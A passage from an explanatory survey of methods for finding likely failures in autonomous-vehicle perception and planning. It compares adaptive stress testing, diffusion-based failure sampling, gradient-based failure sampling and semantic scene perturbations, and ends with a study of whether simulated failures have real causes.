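The deletion search, which uses the detector's internal features and doesn't account for weather, made the system fail in the most scenes, but it removed about 200 times the share of the vehicle's points that AST removed. Delecki and colleagues consider such aggressive deletions unlikely in the real world. A developer who ranked the searches by failure rate alone would choose the one that provides the least information about failures in rain.

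The 0.04% figure is surprisingly small, less than half a point on a vehicle with 1,000 points. If it is correct, most of the failures under AST must have come from shifted and scattered points, not missing ones.

The deletion search also found no errors in path prediction, because the system makes no prediction for a vehicle it has lost track of. In lighter rain, AST found prediction errors in 29.3% of scenes, compared with 21.9% for random sampling, and the failures it found were more probable. In one scene, the rain made a car accelerating straight ahead seem to turn into the lane of the vehicle under test, which could make that vehicle brake hard for no reason.

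Random sampling found failures in a quarter of the scenes within 2,000 tries, so these failures were far more common than one in a billion. AST took 90 minutes per scene, compared with 60 for random sampling and 200 for the deletion search.

### A commercial truck

Most research on likely failures has used simple driver models that crash easily. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck, with support from the company Torc Robotics. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while noise distorts its reported position. A standard driver model from academic research crashed in 40.1% of random runs. The commercial planner didn't crash in any of 2,000, which rules out only collision rates above about 0.15% at 95% confidence.

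Warner and colleagues compared AST with diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), which trains a diffusion model to propose noise. DiFS starts with random noise sequences, simulates each one and keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together. It then retrains the diffusion model on these, draws new sequences and repeats the selection. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024), which introduced the method, reports that DiFS samples matched the true distribution of failures better than earlier methods on five problems with up to 1,200 dimensions.

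| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Both learned methods had already used 1,000 training runs. AST found collisions about 30 times as often as DiFS, but the collisions DiFS found were much more likely, with log-probabilities similar to those of ordinary random runs. The log-probabilities are not exactly comparable, because each is summed only up to the collision and so depends on when the collision happens.

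AST rewards probability but found the less likely failures, possibly because it penalizes runs without a collision. In tuning runs, raising this penalty, $\alpha$, from 500 to 10,000 increased the collision rate from 45% to 96% but lowered the average log-probability from −2,465 to −5,360. With a large penalty, the adversary gains more from ensuring a collision than from finding a likelier one. Its failures also tended to follow a single pattern. A collision required noise that pushed the other vehicle's reported position to the left, but the adversary first pushed it to the right for no benefit. So although AST aims for the most likely failure, a trained adversary can settle on a much less likely one.

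DiFS produced nine collisions and ten near misses. In four of the collisions, the truck could not physically have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner, so those are the ones its developers could prevent by changing it.

The noise in this test changes reported positions, not camera images or LiDAR scans. The study used no perception model, so it doesn't show that any real scene would cause these errors. The planner tests by Sadeghi and colleagues have the same limit. Warner and colleagues treated their noise model as the largest error a safety specification would allow, with a standard deviation along the road of 1 m plus 2% of the distance. They did not measure a real sensor's noise, but argued that a sensor within the specification should be at least as safe.

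That argument covers the size of the errors but not their persistence. The noise model draws an independent error with mean zero at each step, so the chance that 100 errors average a full standard deviation to the left is below $10^{-22}$. But a sensor mounted slightly askew could produce such a shift on every drive, so a failure caused by that shift may be routine even if it is nearly impossible under the noise model.

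### Gradients that take probability into account

AST and DiFS treat the system as a black box, but a search for likely failures can also use gradients. One way is to add the log-probability of the disturbance to the loss. Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, define a cost $J(d)$ that is high when a disturbance $d$ leads to a bad outcome, and look for high values of

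$$J_r(d)=J(d)+\log p(d)$$

Suppose $d$ is a single number that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the cost is $J(d)=2d$. A search on the cost alone would raise $d$ to whatever limit the tester had set. With the probability term, the gradient is $2-d$, so the search stops at $d=2$. When $p$ is a bell curve, the term penalizes the squared size of the change, much like the size penalty in Carlini and Wagner's search. But where the search stops depends on the units of the cost. If the tester doubles $J$, it stops at $d=4$, a much less likely disturbance.

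Climbing to one maximum finds only one failure. To find many, Dawson and Fan draw samples from a distribution proportional to $p(d)\,e^{J(d)}$, which in the example is a bell curve centred on 2. Their sampler takes a gradient step, adds random noise, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that makes the samples follow this distribution. The noise lets the search leave a local maximum, where PGD would have to restart from a new point.

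The test problems included power grids with failing lines and drones flying in formation through wind. Sampling with gradients usually converged in fewer than half as many rounds as sampling without them, and its advantage grew with the number of variables, but each round took two to three times as long. In the formation and power grid problems, plain gradient ascent wrongly indicated that a redesign had removed all failures, while 100,000 random tests still showed many bad outcomes. The failures it found were real, but they covered too few of the ways in which the system could fail. *RADIUM* (2024) reports that sampling a range of control policies also gave better repairs than optimising a single policy by gradient.

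Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, sample from the failures themselves instead of from costly outcomes in general. A run without a failure has probability zero under this distribution, so it has no slope for a gradient method to follow. They therefore replace the sharp boundary with a narrow bell curve. If $\Delta(d)$ is the distance to failure, such as the smallest gap between a car and a pedestrian, the sampler uses

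$$\log \mathcal{N}\big(\Delta(d)\mid 0,\epsilon\big)+\log p(d)$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the bell curve's density and a smaller $\epsilon$ makes the boundary sharper. The gradient now leads from safe runs towards failures, while $\log p(d)$ keeps the disturbances plausible.

In a simulation of a car approaching a crosswalk, 78% of the method's 20,000 samples ended in a collision, compared with 0.05% for random sampling. The paper reports a speed advantage of 5 to 10 times, but by its counts and run times (about 15,600 collisions in 40 minutes against 10 in 3 minutes), the advantage is roughly 100 times for this scenario. The samples were also more varied. The other methods found only collisions caused by sensor noise, while the gradient method also found ones in which the pedestrian changed course. In extreme cases, a pedestrian walked into a car that had already stopped, which counted as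 a failure only because the requirement forbade any collision, whoever caused it.

Neither of these 2023 studies differentiated through a perception model. Both methods need a known probability for each disturbance and a simulator with usable derivatives. For small Gaussian errors in brightness, a tester could add the log-probability directly to PGD's loss. Rain is harder because it removes LiDAR points at random, and the change from present to absent can't be differentiated. The tester would have to smooth the rain model, as Cao and colleagues smoothed Apollo's cell count, or use a search without gradients.

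### Changing the scene instead of the pixels

A search can also avoid many implausible inputs by restricting what it may change. Seshia, Jha and Dreossi (2020), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, argue for semantic perturbations, which alter meaningful properties of the scene, such as the position of a vehicle or the brightness of the light. They want developers to give priority to changes that could arise naturally, though they don't dismiss arbitrary pixel changes, which matter for security. Semantic changes produce scenes that people can describe, usually with far fewer parameters than pixels, which makes searches without gradients practical.

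The search is also meant to concentrate on errors that endanger the vehicle. The example is an emergency braking system that must keep a car at least 2 m from any obstacle. The method first simulates the system with a perfect image classifier, and then with one that is always wrong. The classifier decides the outcome in situations that are safe in the first simulation and unsafe in the second, so the method searches for misclassified images only in those situations. It then checks in the full simulation whether each error breaks the 2 m rule. With the Inception-v3 classifier, one misclassified car was too far away to matter, but another, slightly on the wrong side of the road, was close enough to be dangerous.

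Repairing such failures proved difficult. Seshia and colleagues trained a small network to detect cows on a simulated road, then retrained it on images it had misclassified. The retrained network reached about 92% accuracy on validation images. The car still hit the cow in the configurations the search had found, though at lower speeds because the network detected the cow earlier.

A semantic perturbation can still be unlikely. Alcorn and colleagues' school buses lying on their roofs, for example, are easy to describe but rare in traffic. To judge how likely a failure is, a tester also needs probabilities for the scene parameters. Seshia and colleagues point to Scenic, a programming language for specifying possible scenes and how likely each one is.

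### Whether a simulated failure has a real cause

Even a plausible simulated scene can produce a failure that would not occur on a real street. For example, a detector might miss a pedestrian because the renderer draws skin or shadows badly. A search in simulation can also miss real failures. Dawson and Fan note that their method can find only failures that the simulator models, so finding none doesn't rule out failures caused by effects the simulator leaves out.

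In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) object to the usual test of a simulator, which is whether a model's outputs on simulated and real images agree, because a model can give the same output for different reasons. They used 96 real street images, synthetic counterparts from ten image generators, and three fixed models, which predicted the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. For each image, they used gradients to search for a small change that would shift the model's output by a set amount. They treated the pixels that changed most as a map of the evidence behind the output, and compared the maps for the real and synthetic images.

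Similar outputs did not reliably indicate similar evidence. The rank correlation between output agreement and the difference in evidence was +0.22 for steering, −0.14 for the drivable area and −0.09 for lane lines. A reliable indicator would have given a strongly negative value. In 426 of 2,880 comparisons (14.8%), the synthetic image and the output both looked good but the evidence differed markedly. That share is only slightly above the 13.5% expected if the two were unrelated, so the count adds little to the correlations.

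In a control experiment, Safaei and colleagues tested whether the maps can detect a wrong reason for a prediction. They trained one copy of the steering model to read a small planted patch that indicated the correct angle, and another to keep using the road. On test images where both copies agreed equally well with the original model, the first copy's map put 3.5 times as much weight on the patch as expected by chance, and the second copy's map put 0.7 times as much. The maps can therefore reveal a hidden shortcut, at least in the steering model, but they are less reliable for measuring smaller differences. Results from a second way of computing the evidence correlated strongly with the first for the drivable area (0.87), but only weakly for steering (0.13) and lane lines (0.11).

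The study covered only five simulated scenes and did not select images on which the models failed, so it doesn't show how often a simulated failure has an artificial cause. The most direct way to check a particular failure is to recreate the scene with a real sensor. *LiDAR-Adv* did this with a printed object, and the tests on commercial cars used printed signs, most of which had no effect. Safaei and colleagues suggest using their comparison earlier in the process. A difference in evidence is a reason to doubt a simulated result or send it for manual review, but a match doesn't show that the vehicle is safe.
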